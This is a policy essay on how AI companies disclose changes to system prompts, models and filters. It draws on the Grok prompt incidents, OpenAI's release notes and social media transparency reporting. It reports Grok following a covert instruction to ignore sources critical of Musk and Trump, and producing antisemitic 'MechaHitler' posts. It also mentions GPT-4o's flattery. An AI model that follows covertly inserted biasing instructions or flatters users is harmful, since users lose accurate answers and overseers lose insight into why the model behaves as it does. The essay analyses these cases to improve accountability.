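In February 2025, some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and then asked to see its reasoning. Grok reported an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote that a former OpenAI employee at xAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out. Users could catch the edit because xAI didn't hide its prompts, which Babuschkin said was deliberate. But his posts on X were the main record of the change, and one of them has since disappeared.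 heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) both dated the incident to February 2024, a year too early.

Early on May 14, 2025, somebody edited the prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about topics such as a baseball player's salary and HBO's name changes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk has promoted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed "an unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

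When the prompts appeared, heise found mainly technical instructions in them and no sign of political influence. These were presumably the repaired prompts, so readers couldn't learn much from them about the line that had caused the trouble. Grok did give the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of that line, but as Platformer warned, chatbots can make such things up.

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". This time the public could consult a record. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. Journalists pointed to that line, and Willison's best guess was that it and a neighboring line about media bias caused the problem.

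xAI gave a different explanation three days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to "an upstream code path" had brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The company ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, those instructions led Grok to join in.

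The timing fits xAI's account fairly well. The update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 6 p.m. in New York, around when Grok began calling its earlier posts an unacceptable error, according to Czopek. But the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in the GitHub repository, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. If xAI is right, the published prompt gave outsiders a plausible but incorrect explanation for Grok's behavior.

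The fault began in the harness and affected Grok's behavior through the prompt. The weights may also have contributed, because a prompt can only bring out what a model is already disposed to write. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit could make other companies' models produce Nazi content. Musk instead said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and Grok's output attributed the behavior to "an earlier model iteration". Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal from the research organization GovAI, attributes the July posts to an unauthorized prompt change. xAI gave that explanation for the May incident, but not for the July posts.

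The repository worked much better a week later. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI described both faults and published the exact sentences it had added to correct them, so a user who got a different answer the next day could trace it to a particular instruction. xAI didn't publish measurements of how well the corrections worked.

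### What became of the GitHub record

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly publishing the full text of Grok's prompts. At the time, xAI's public repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and the text that xAI inserts before developers' own prompts in its API.

xAI last updated it on November 18, 2025. SpaceXAI's own GitHub page still gave that date in September 2026, ten months later. An independent index, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, had already put the last change six months back at the end of May 2026, even though its description of the repository called it "actively updated". The company hasn't given up on openness altogether. In September it was updating the public code for X's recommendation algorithm and for grok-build, the harness of its coding agent.

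Someone probably stopped copying the prompts over, because a company that edited them several times in July 2025 alone is unlikely to have left them unchanged for ten months. In July 2025, Willison had called the manual process "clearly not adequate" and recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. If it did, ten months without an update would be fairly good evidence that the prompts hadn't changed.

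Automatic updates wouldn't have been enough in July 2025, though. The repository holds templates, which the harness fills in and combines with other text. If old instructions enter from another part of the code, readers will have the wrong prompt even if every published template is accurate. A company that wants its record to help with attribution should also publish examples of the finished text that reaches the model, with users' data removed.

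### Anthropic's prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its chat apps since August 2024. Willison had Claude Code turn the page of prompts into files with a browsable history, which he used to compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's record has stayed current for longer than xAI's, but by late November 2026 it included a warning that it was incomplete. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which applies to some of the chats that don't use web search. All other chats, including every chat that uses web search, run on versions that users can't look up. A copy of the page from late October doesn't include this warning. Anthropic may have started using several versions since then, or may only have started to mention them. Either way, people who use web search can't infer from an unchanged page that their own prompt is unchanged.

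The page covers the chat apps but not Claude Code, so the length limit of April 2026 wouldn't have appeared there. Outsiders can sometimes find what the page omits, as Willison did in October 2025 by intercepting Claude Code's prompt.

Most companies publish less. In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts at six of the eight companies it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI has published the instructions for its coding agent Codex, but developers who write their own prompts for its models may not know everything those models receive. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date when he used it through the API, though he hadn't supplied it. Another user extracted what looked like a hidden prompt containing the date and a default level of detail.

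The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition revised its questions and added companies. The total score is a poor measure of how well a company records changes, because it also covers subjects such as training data and computing power.

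### OpenAI's promise, checked against its notes

When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. A week later, OpenAI admitted that it had said too little in its notes. It promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain the known limitations of each.

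OpenAI's notes that June were mixed. A note on voice mode frankly listed the feature's limitations, including stray sounds that resembled advertisements. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini after automatic monitoring found more flagged content. But the notes have no entry for that version's deployment less than a week earlier, so anyone relying on them learned of the change only when OpenAI reversed it.

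The table covers the 2026 notes about changes to the style or thinking time of models already in ChatGPT. The October note comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's announcements.

| Date of note | What changed | Layer named | Drawbacks mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational | System prompt | None |
| February 4 | GPT-5.2 Thinking got less time to think at some settings | Thinking-time setting | One cut was a mistake |
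| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant became more measured in tone | None | None |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer teasing phrases | None | None |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant became easier to read | None | Loss of canvas, an editing tool |
| October 29 | GPT-6 in Chat became briefer and less flattering | None | None |

OpenAI has therefore kept part of its promise. It now announces changes in tone that it might once have left out, and the October note specifies that on the Plus and Pro plans, the change affects only the model that takes over after a user reaches the GPT-6 message limit. But four of the six notes don't name a layer, and most don't mention any drawback. A user who noticed the tone shift in January and again in February could attribute the first shift to the prompt but would have to guess what caused the second.

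The February 4 note is the most informative of the six, but it came late. OpenAI had shortened thinking times on January 10 because users seemed to prefer faster answers, and it had accidentally shortened the Extended setting as well. For 25 days, people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it than before. Users who complained in January that the model had become hasty were right, but the notes available then didn't explain why.

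It is harder to check whether OpenAI announces every change. When people noticed ChatGPT swearing in August 2026, the model notes for that month contained only an update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Readers couldn't tell from the notes whether OpenAI had changed the model's language without announcing it. Readers also have to know which page to check. The October change in flattery appears in the model notes, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for the same day list only larger usage allowances.

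In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how a new GPT-4o's behavior differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. That is a fair reason to be vague about the effect of a change, but the company should still say which layer it changed, because it doesn't need a benchmark to know whether it retrained the model or edited the prompt.

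### What a published prompt can prove

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue that a prompt is evidence of what a developer wants but only weak evidence of what the model will do. The same instruction can have different effects depending on its phrasing, the length of the conversation, the model and the other safeguards. People interpret "be truthful" using social knowledge built up over a lifetime, while a model responds to statistical patterns from its training. If regulators certified systems based on their prompts, a company could publish admirable instructions and use fine-tuning to get the behavior it actually wanted.

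This is a good argument against treating prompts as proof of safety, but attribution requires less of them. An investigator who sees that behavior changed on Tuesday needs to know what else changed that day, and a dated prompt helps even if nobody can predict the effect of its wording. Neumann and colleagues accept that versions can help researchers find out who changed an instruction, when and why. They want companies to publish the reason for each edit, the people who approved it, and tests of its effect, repeated after every update.

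Grok's July failure is evidence both for and against keeping a public record. The published prompt led people to suspect wording that xAI later said was not the cause. But because the repository kept old versions, Willison could check xAI's explanation, and he found that the lines xAI blamed had never been public. Without that history, xAI could have blamed any wording, and nobody outside the company could have known whether it had been published.

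Behavior specifications have a similar weakness. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, adjusting some default behaviors and dropping most of its detailed style guidance. The same day, it announced that GPT-6 would flatter users less. Neither announcement mentions a connection, and a company can revise its specification months before or after it trains a model to match, so the shared date doesn't show that one change caused the other.

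Chan proposes that companies report how well their models follow these documents. For each behavior in the specification, the system card would include a test result or explain why there isn't one. Companies would publish further results after release and keep a publicly accessible list of serious violations. They would also describe who is responsible for adherence and how they protect the system prompt from unauthorized edits. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 had no measures to prevent such edits, though three months earlier the company had blamed one for the South Africa posts.

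Regular adherence results would also help with attribution if the company ran the same tests before and after each change. Even small drops can matter, since a fall from 98 to 95 percent raises violations from 20 to 50 per thousand tests. Chan warns that such percentages can be hard to interpret and that different companies' results may not be comparable. Pressure to score well could also lead companies to write vaguer specifications. Comparing a system with its own previous configuration avoids comparisons between companies, but a company could still choose easy tests.

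### Which changes deserve a notice

If companies published every change in one place, the important ones would be hard to find. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have 16 entries for September 29, 2026, including ones about a $500 subscription and a plugin that takes notes in meetings, and only one is mainly about a new model. Companies could instead keep two records. A complete log, mainly for investigators, would have one dated line for every change to every layer. Change notices, which take more work to write and read, would cover only the changes that users have reason to care about. Four questions can help decide which changes need a notice.

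| Question | A log entry is enough | Favors a notice |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the effect? | No larger than the difference between two tests of the old configuration | Larger than that, or the company made the change in order to alter answers |
| How many people does it affect? | A few people, rarely | More than about 1 percent of a product's users, or a smaller group often |
| How sensitive is the subject? | Formatting, greetings and the like | Health, safety, politics, law, money, children, or the company's own interests |
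| How easily can people undo it? | A setting restores the old behavior, and bad answers do no lasting harm | No such setting exists, or people and agents will act on the answers before anyone notices a problem |

A company should publish a notice whenever a change involves a sensitive subject. For other subjects, it should publish one if the effect is large and the change either affects many people or is hard to undo. The 1 percent figure is a judgment call, and a product with a billion users might need a lower one.

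Grok's February 2025 instruction affected only people who asked about misinformation, but it would have required a notice because it concerned politics and the company's owner. OpenAI's January 2026 cut in thinking time would have required one because it was deliberate and changed the default for many people. The two stray newline characters that OpenAI found in Codex's input would go in the log. The Claude Code length limit would have needed a notice from the first day, even though testing hadn't found any harm, because Anthropic added it to change the answers of everyone using the affected models. OpenAI acknowledges in *What to expect when models change* that even subtle changes may affect people's workflows, which is a good reason not to wait for evidence of harm.

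No test of this kind would have caught the July 2025 Grok update in advance, because xAI didn't expect it to change Grok's answers. The main reason to keep the complete log is that when an unexpected problem like this occurs, the company can look up what it deployed in the preceding hours and publish a notice about the change responsible.

Experiments need different treatment, because telling half the test group that the new version is more concise may influence the ratings the company is trying to collect. But an experiment on 1 percent of 100 million users still reaches a million people, and some of them will wonder why their chatbot changed. The settings page could show whether an account is in an experiment, with a code that users can quote in a complaint and a button for leaving. Within a month of the experiment's end, the company would publish what it had tested, including the versions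 it abandoned. It should use volunteers for experiments on sensitive subjects. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, which would suit this purpose.

In an emergency, the company should make the repair first. Within a day, it could publish a short notice giving the time, the layer, the product and when to expect the details. This information rarely helps an attacker. OpenAI's entry about GPT-4o on April 29, 2025, promptly announced the return to the old version but left out the prompt edit from two nights earlier. Users who had noticed the flattery easing on Sunday night wouldn't have learned from it that a different layer was responsible.

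### A change notice template

Every notice should have the same fields, so that readers can compare notices and programs can search them. The example below covers the line Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026. The middle column uses only what the company knew when it made the change, and the right column adds what it found later.

| Field | First version, April 16 | Corrected version |
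|---|---|---|
| Layer | System prompt. New weights (Opus 4.7) came out the same day. | Unchanged |
| What changed | New line limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needs more | Anthropic has removed the line |
| Dates | From April 16 | April 16 to 20 |
| Products | Claude Code. Not the API. | Unchanged. Affected models include Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. |
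| Intended effect | Less wordy answers, especially from Opus 4.7 | Unchanged |
| Measured effect | No harm found in several weeks of internal tests | A 3 percent drop on one broader evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Number of tasks not published. |
| Confidence in the attribution | Not applicable, since there is no fault to explain | Moderate. Both models did worse with the line, but the drop was small and other prompt changes contributed. |
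| Later corrections | None | Measured effect and confidence revised after line-by-line tests of the prompt |

The first version would have been useful even though its test results turned out too optimistic. A developer whose agent became curt and careless on April 17 could have read it, suspected the length limit, and told Claude to ignore that limit. The developer would also have learned from the layer's entry that new weights had arrived the same day.

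Companies will probably be most tempted to leave out the "Confidence in the attribution" field, because it requires them to admit doubt. A simple scale would be enough. Confidence is high when engineers can reproduce the fault and make it disappear by reversing one change, moderate when the tests favor one cause but don't rule out chance or a second layer, and low when the main evidence is that the dates of the change and the decline match. The rating should apply to the general decline, not to any one user's bad session, which may have had another cause.

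Corrections should appear beside the original text. On July 9, 2025, Musk blamed Grok's eagerness to please, and two days later xAI blamed old instructions. Someone who read only the first explanation might still think the weights were the whole problem. If both explanations were in a single dated notice, that reader could see which one the company had settled on and what evidence had changed its mind.

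## What social media moderation reports teach about publishing numbers

A change notice describes one change. Readers can't learn from it how many requests a filter stopped last quarter, or how many of those were harmless. They can learn this only if the company publishes figures regularly, as some internet companies have done since 2010.

Social media companies remove posts, limit accounts, and downrank posts, which means showing them lower in feeds and search results. For an AI company, blocking a request is like removing a post. Secretly weakening an answer is like downranking, because the user still gets an answer but can't see what the company did to it. Rerouting is closest to limiting an account, because the user can carry on with a reduced service. Social media platforms have published billions of records of their moderation decisions, and a large share of those records contain almost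 no information.

### From government requests to a public database

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) describes Google's first transparency report, published in 2010, which covered requests from governments. Brazil, for example, had made 398 requests to remove more than 19,000 items, and Google had complied with 68 of the requests. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and 88 had done so by 2021. In 2015, the marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report on how it enforced its own rules.

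In May 2018, a coalition of organizations, advocates and academics wrote the Santa Clara Principles, asking platforms to publish comprehensive numbers, give affected users clear notice, and offer a robust appeals process. The principles are voluntary, so each company still chose what to count and how. Few gave outsiders enough access to check the results.

Governments then made some reporting compulsory. From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to report twice a year on how they handled complaints about illegal content. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also covers individual decisions. A platform that restricts someone's post or account must give that person a statement of reasons and send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. The database opened in September 2023 and held 2.8 billion statements by January 20, 2024,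 according to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024).

### Complaints that Facebook left out

In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its NetzDG report for the first half of 2018 (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). Facebook had reported far fewer complaints than YouTube (215,000) or Twitter (265,000). According to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*, the office assumed that many people had complained through Facebook's ordinary flagging tool and that the report had left those complaints out. The office had to assume this because only Facebook could count them.

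An AI company could undercount complaints in the same way without publishing a false number. Someone whose harmless question triggers a filter can press a feedback button, write to customer support, complain to the app's developer, post about it on X, or reword the question without complaining. If the company counts only button presses, a filter that annoys many people can appear to generate few complaints, and moving the button to a less obvious place will reduce the count further. A report should list every channel for complaints and give a separate total for each. It should also estimate how many people reword a blocked request, since most of them never complain.

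### A small number of decisions, or six million accounts

Facebook's cross-check program gave some users an extra layer of review. Facebook usually removed a post immediately if it appeared to break the rules, but a post by someone on a cross-check list stayed up until a person had looked at it. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes the purpose as preventing over-enforcement, which is a reasonable aim for a system that makes millions of decisions a day.

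Facebook told the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, that the cross-check program applied to "a small number of decisions". The Wall Street Journal found that the program covered almost six million accounts, according to ITPro's *Facebook's Oversight Board demands more transparency*. Both statements could be accurate, because the first is about decisions and the second is about accounts. Facebook later conceded to the Board that its phrase could mislead, and explained that the numbers seem small to teams that handle millions of decisions a day. It also hadn't mentioned cross-check when it referred Donald Trump's case to the Board, and the Board learned of the program's role only by asking. A 2019 internal review had already concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly", according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's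 cross-check program*.

In December 2022, the Oversight Board reported that Meta took more than five days on average to decide about listed users' posts, which stayed visible while they were likely to spread most. The Board also found that Meta had chosen many of those users for business reasons and didn't tell users whether they were on a list. It saw no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate, even though the program was meant to avoid mistakes. Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions a day at the time, so even 99 percent accuracy would have left a million mistakes a day.

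AI companies have their own lists. Anthropic, for example, loosens its safeguards for verified professionals. Such exemptions have good reasons, but they can distort an average. Suppose a filter flags 2 percent of everyone's requests, and the company then exempts its largest customers, who send half the traffic. The published rate falls to 1 percent, although the filter still flags 2 percent of everyone else's requests. The same problem affects any overall trigger rate, including Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent of sessions for Fable 5. Readers need separate rates for ordinary, verified and exempt accounts, and the number of accounts in each group.

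### A missing quarter and a data set missing half the users

In August 2021, Facebook published a report on the content Americans viewed most in the second quarter. The New York Times then revealed that Facebook had prepared a report for the first quarter and shelved it. The most viewed link that quarter, seen by nearly 54 million US users, was a Chicago Tribune page about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, according to WHYY's *Facebook's most viewed article in early 2021 raised doubt about COVID vaccine*. The Times found that executives had worried the report would make the company look bad. Spokesperson Andy Stone said Facebook had wanted to make "key fixes to the system" before publishing it.

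The article was factual, and its popularity didn't show that Facebook had broken its own rules. Publishing the report would probably have done less damage than shelving it. But readers of the second-quarter report couldn't tell that an earlier report was missing, because Facebook hadn't published any before.

An AI company could do the same by publishing its false positive rate for the first time just after narrowing a classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an 85 percent fall in biology fallbacks, a figure that is more informative to a reader who already has the one for July. Announcing the publication dates and the list of figures in advance would remedy this, because anyone could then see when a report is missing.

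The second-quarter report also exposed a gap in a large data set that Facebook had been giving academics. The data covered links that people shared, including how often users viewed and clicked them. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared it with the new report and found that they didn't match, according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. Facebook had accidentally left out the roughly half of its US users who had no detectable political leaning. One researcher who joined a call with the company said that all 47 people on it had projects at risk and that some projects were "completely destroyed".

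Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) published an addendum to their earlier research note after repeating the analysis with corrected data. They had originally found that the data set exaggerated fake news's share of clicks by as much as four times, because it included only links with at least 100 public shares. When the missing users were restored, fake news fell from 10 to 7 percent of clicks in the data set, which still exaggerated the share by about three times. Omitting these users had made Facebook look worse than it was, so faults in a company's figures are not always self-serving.

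AI companies could easily produce a similar gap. If a company shares conversations with researchers but leaves out business customers and users who opted out of data collection, the sample may contain too much homework and too little legal or medical work. A filter's error rate in that sample could differ greatly from its overall error rate.

Giglietto caught the mistake because Facebook had published two accounts of the same activity. AI companies could deliberately make such comparisons possible. Anthropic's API returns a code for each classifier refusal, so a large customer can count the ones it receives. If Anthropic also gave each customer an official total each month, both could see any discrepancy.

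### Twitter's denial of shadowbanning

In 2018, two Twitter executives defined shadowbanning as "deliberately making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge, and then wrote, "We do not shadow ban." The passage, quoted in *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018), adds that Twitter ranks tweets and search results, and that people can always see tweets from accounts they follow, although they may have to go directly to the profile. Twitter could therefore keep an account out of search results and still deny shadowbanning it.

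In December 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the journalist Bari Weiss described internal records of a practice called "visibility filtering". Twitter had put the Stanford professor Jay Bhattacharya on a "Trends Blacklist", which kept his tweets from trending, and the talk-show host Dan Bongino on a "Search Blacklist" at one point, according to ProMarket's *What's in the Twitter Files* (2023). It had set the activist Charlie Kirk's account to "Do Not Amplify". Axios' *Musk's second "Twitter Files" claims "secret blacklists"* (2022) noted that Twitter had long said it might reduce the reach of users who broke its rules, but hadn't always disclosed when it did so or who decided. It also noted that shadowbanning has no agreed definition. Twitter's denial that it shadowbanned users was defensible under its own definition, but of little use to someone who wanted to know why fewer people were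 seeing their tweets.

Twitter sometimes blamed bugs for shadow bans. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested this explanation on about 2.5 million profiles. Random bugs should have scattered the limited accounts across the network, but these accounts tended to cluster among accounts that interacted with one another. The researchers concluded that random bugs were statistically unlikely to be the cause. The clustering doesn't prove intent, because a faulty ranking program that considers a user's contacts could also produce it.

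Denials like this also affect how much users trust their own observations. The communication scholar Kelley Cotter studied Instagram influencers who believed the platform was shadowbanning them while it denied the practice. In a 2021 article, she called this "black box gaslighting", meaning that a company can use its authority over its own algorithm to make users doubt what they have noticed. Interviews can't establish how many of the influencers had lost reach because of a hidden limit, and some had probably just posted things that interested fewer people. The influencers couldn't tell which explanation applied to them, and a developer who suspects that Claude is holding back has the same problem. A Dutch court has since ruled against X, formerly Twitter, over an unexplained limit on one user's account.

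"Degrade", "throttle" and "sabotage" have no agreed definitions either, and Anthropic's denial in November 2026 left similar room for doubt. A better denial would state that between two dates the company didn't add hidden instructions, apply a steering vector or adapter, or change the model for requests on a given subject, and would name any exceptions. A statement about specific operations could still be false, but an unusual definition couldn't make it technically true.

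### Millions of identical reasons

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements that platforms sent to the EU database over ten days in November 2023. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences in the field for the facts behind each decision: "This content was determined to violate terms of use" and the same sentence about accounts. Google Shopping, which submitted more than half of the statements, used one template for 99.5 percent of its submissions. Users can't learn from such a statement which part of a post was the problem, so they can't argue that the platform got it wrong.

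The database's design contributed to this. Many fields were optional or applied only under certain conditions, and there was no field for how to appeal, although the DSA requires platforms to give users that information. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also argues that the structure of the reporting tools lets platforms comply formally while giving only minimal or vague details.

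Downranking was hard to find in the platforms' reports. Platforms labeled only 0.08 percent of visibility restrictions as demotion and put 8 percent under "other". Kaushal and colleagues found that nearly all of the "other" cases were reduced reach, such as videos that TikTok-style feeds wouldn't recommend or posts with "limited distribution". A reader who searched for demotions would have missed about 99 percent of these cases. If AI companies had to report their interventions in a form with an "other" category, they might well put weakened answers there too.

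Some statements were also implausible. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared 353 million statements from eight social networks with the companies' own reports. X marked every statement as involving no automation, but in its own report it attributed 36.5 percent of its actions on content and 74.3 percent of its actions on accounts to automated means. X also stated that it had acted on every item the day it appeared, which would be hard to do without automation.

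The EU responded with a common template for the summary reports, starting with the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first of these reports against 630 million statements in the database. The table shows how many actions four platforms recorded in their reports and in the database when they enforced their own terms on their own initiative. The two figures for each platform should match.

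| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |

The database's figure isn't always the smaller one. For actions that followed users' reports of illegal content, Snapchat sent the database about 1.76 million statements but counted 2,961 actions in its report. The common template made these discrepancies easier to find, but it couldn't show which figure was right. An AI company that publishes a total for its filters should also say which system produced the total and what counts as one event. If a classifier flags a request, a second model answers it, and a second classifier then stops the answer, the company could count one event or three.

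### Why "109,400 dangerous requests blocked" misleads

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests in a month and 0.1 percent of them are harmful. A classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| **Harmless** | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| **Total** | 109,400 | 9,890,600 | 10,000,000 |

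Only about 9 percent of the flagged requests are harmful. If the company announced that it had blocked 109,400 dangerous requests, it would be exaggerating more than elevenfold. This can happen even with a fairly good classifier, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate produces many false alarms. If one of the 9,500 harmful requests could have helped someone make a weapon, interrupting 99,900 harmless ones may be justified. The public can judge that only if the company publishes both numbers.

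The total is also a poor guide to trends. If harmful requests doubled to 20,000, the classifier would flag 118,800 requests, only 9 percent more, and someone comparing monthly totals would hardly notice. If the company instead improved the classifier so that it flagged 0.15 percent of harmless requests and caught 94 percent of harmful ones, flags would fall by 78 percent, to about 24,400. Readers might then conclude that harmful requests had fallen, even though what people were asking hadn't changed.

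Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is no better. This classifier is 99.0 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate. Recall is the share of violations that a system catches. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube's report for late 2025 gave an accuracy of 98.9 percent and a recall of 0.15 percent for automated moderation of users' content, which would mean that the system missed nearly all violations. That recall is so low, and so far from the 99.96 percent that YouTube reported for ads, that it may reflect an odd method of calculation. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 percent, after rounding, and a recall of 52 percent.

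A company needs to review fairly few flags to estimate what share of them are harmful. If experts review a random sample of 1,000 of the 109,400 flags, they can narrow the share to between about 7 and 10 percent. Missed harmful requests are much harder to count because there are only 500 among 9.9 million unflagged requests, or about one in 20,000. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time, and a careless company might then report that its filter misses nothing. It is better to review more of the requests that scored just below the threshold, correct for oversampling them, and publish the method with the result.

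### What successful appeals can prove

Appeals offer a cheaper check. Users who appeal aren't typical of everyone a platform moderates, so a company can't estimate its overall error rate from them. But each successful appeal is an error that the platform has admitted, so the total sets a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three authors at Meta, turn this into a test. Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and *b* the error rate that it promised not to exceed. Some reversals may not be real admissions, for example if the platform restored a post out of goodwill. If *ε* is the share of such reversals, the platform has missed its target whenever

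(1 − *ε*)*R*/*D* > *b*

In their example, a platform removes a million posts, promises an error rate of at most 3 percent, and later reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7 percent. It has broken its promise unless more than 36 percent of those reversals weren't genuine corrections. Nobody has to review a sample of posts to find this out. The number of reversals can only grow, so the failure can become clear before all the appeals have arrived.

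This test can show that a company broke a promise about its error rate, but not that it kept one. Suppose the company with the chatbot promises that no more than half of its flags will fall on harmless requests, but 91 percent do. To prove from appeals that the promise was broken, the company would have to confirm more than 54,700 errors, so 55 percent of the people it wrongly flagged would have to appeal and win. If only 2 percent did, the minimum error rate would be 1.8 percent, and the company would appear to have kept its promise. AI users will probably appeal less often than people who lose a post, because rewording a question takes a few seconds.

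Agarwal and colleagues also require the company to match each reversal to the period of the original decision. If it flags a request in June and admits the error in August, the error counts in June's figures. The company also has to declare its target beforehand. They point out that the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but not to set a target, so there is often no target to compare the appeal results with.

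### Where the comparison with social media fails

A secretly weakened chatbot answer is harder to detect than a removed or hidden social media post. A post's author keeps a copy, followers may notice when it disappears, and anyone can compare it with the platform's rules. Someone who suspects a search ban can ask a friend to look for the post. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who has no stronger version to compare it with because the model never wrote one. Asking a friend to repeat the question doesn't help much, since two answers to the same question will differ by chance.

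Privacy is also a bigger obstacle for AI companies than for social media platforms. The EU database can describe a decision about a public post without much risk to its author, but a request to a chatbot may concern an illness, a divorce or a crime. Even a bare record that a request triggered a self-harm filter at 2:14 a.m. could be sensitive if it could be linked to a person. AI companies should therefore publish totals rather than a record of each decision, but they should still notify each affected user.

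Some changes also can't be counted as separate decisions. A platform can count the posts it removed, and an AI company can count the requests a classifier flagged. But a limit in the weights, such as the one on Fable 5.2's research skills, could affect every answer on the subject and still appear as zero interventions in a report containing only counts.

AI companies' reports could include a direct estimate of how much an intervention changed a system's answers, which social media reports lack. A company can run the same request with and without a steering vector, or through both the chosen model and the fallback, and compare the answers. It could use test questions or requests from users who have agreed to this. A social media platform can't rerun a past day to find out how many people would have seen a post without downranking.

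### What a periodic AI report should count

A quarterly report could use the table below. Its counts need denominators, because a number of reroutes that is trivial for a large product, such as 40,000, could be a serious problem for a small one.

| Layer | How often it acted, and out of how many | Estimate of error or effect | Changes to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Flags per million requests, by subject and type of account | Share of flags that were harmless and share of harmful requests missed, with sample sizes | New versions and threshold changes, with dates |
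| Router | Share of requests that a different model answered, including later turns of the same conversation | Difference in quality between the two models on those subjects | Changes to the fallback model |
| Adapters and steering vectors | Requests during which each was active, out of all requests | Test results with it on and off, including unrelated subjects | Subjects and groups of users affected |
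| System prompt | Share of conversations under each version | Same tests before and after each major edit | Dated text of each version |
| Weights | Share of requests that each version answered | Same tests on the old and new versions, including refusals of harmless questions | Retraining and deliberate limits on skills |
| Harness | Sessions that each fault affected, out of all that used the feature | How much worse those sessions were, and how long the fault lasted | Faults and repairs |
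| Effort and sampling settings | Share of requests at each setting | Test results under the old and new defaults | Changes to defaults |

Complaints need a separate table, because users often don't know which layer to blame. For each channel, the table would give how many complaints the company received, reviewed and upheld, and the typical wait. The company could then add the layer it found responsible. A large number of complaints with no identified cause would be embarrassing but useful, since it would show how often attribution fails.

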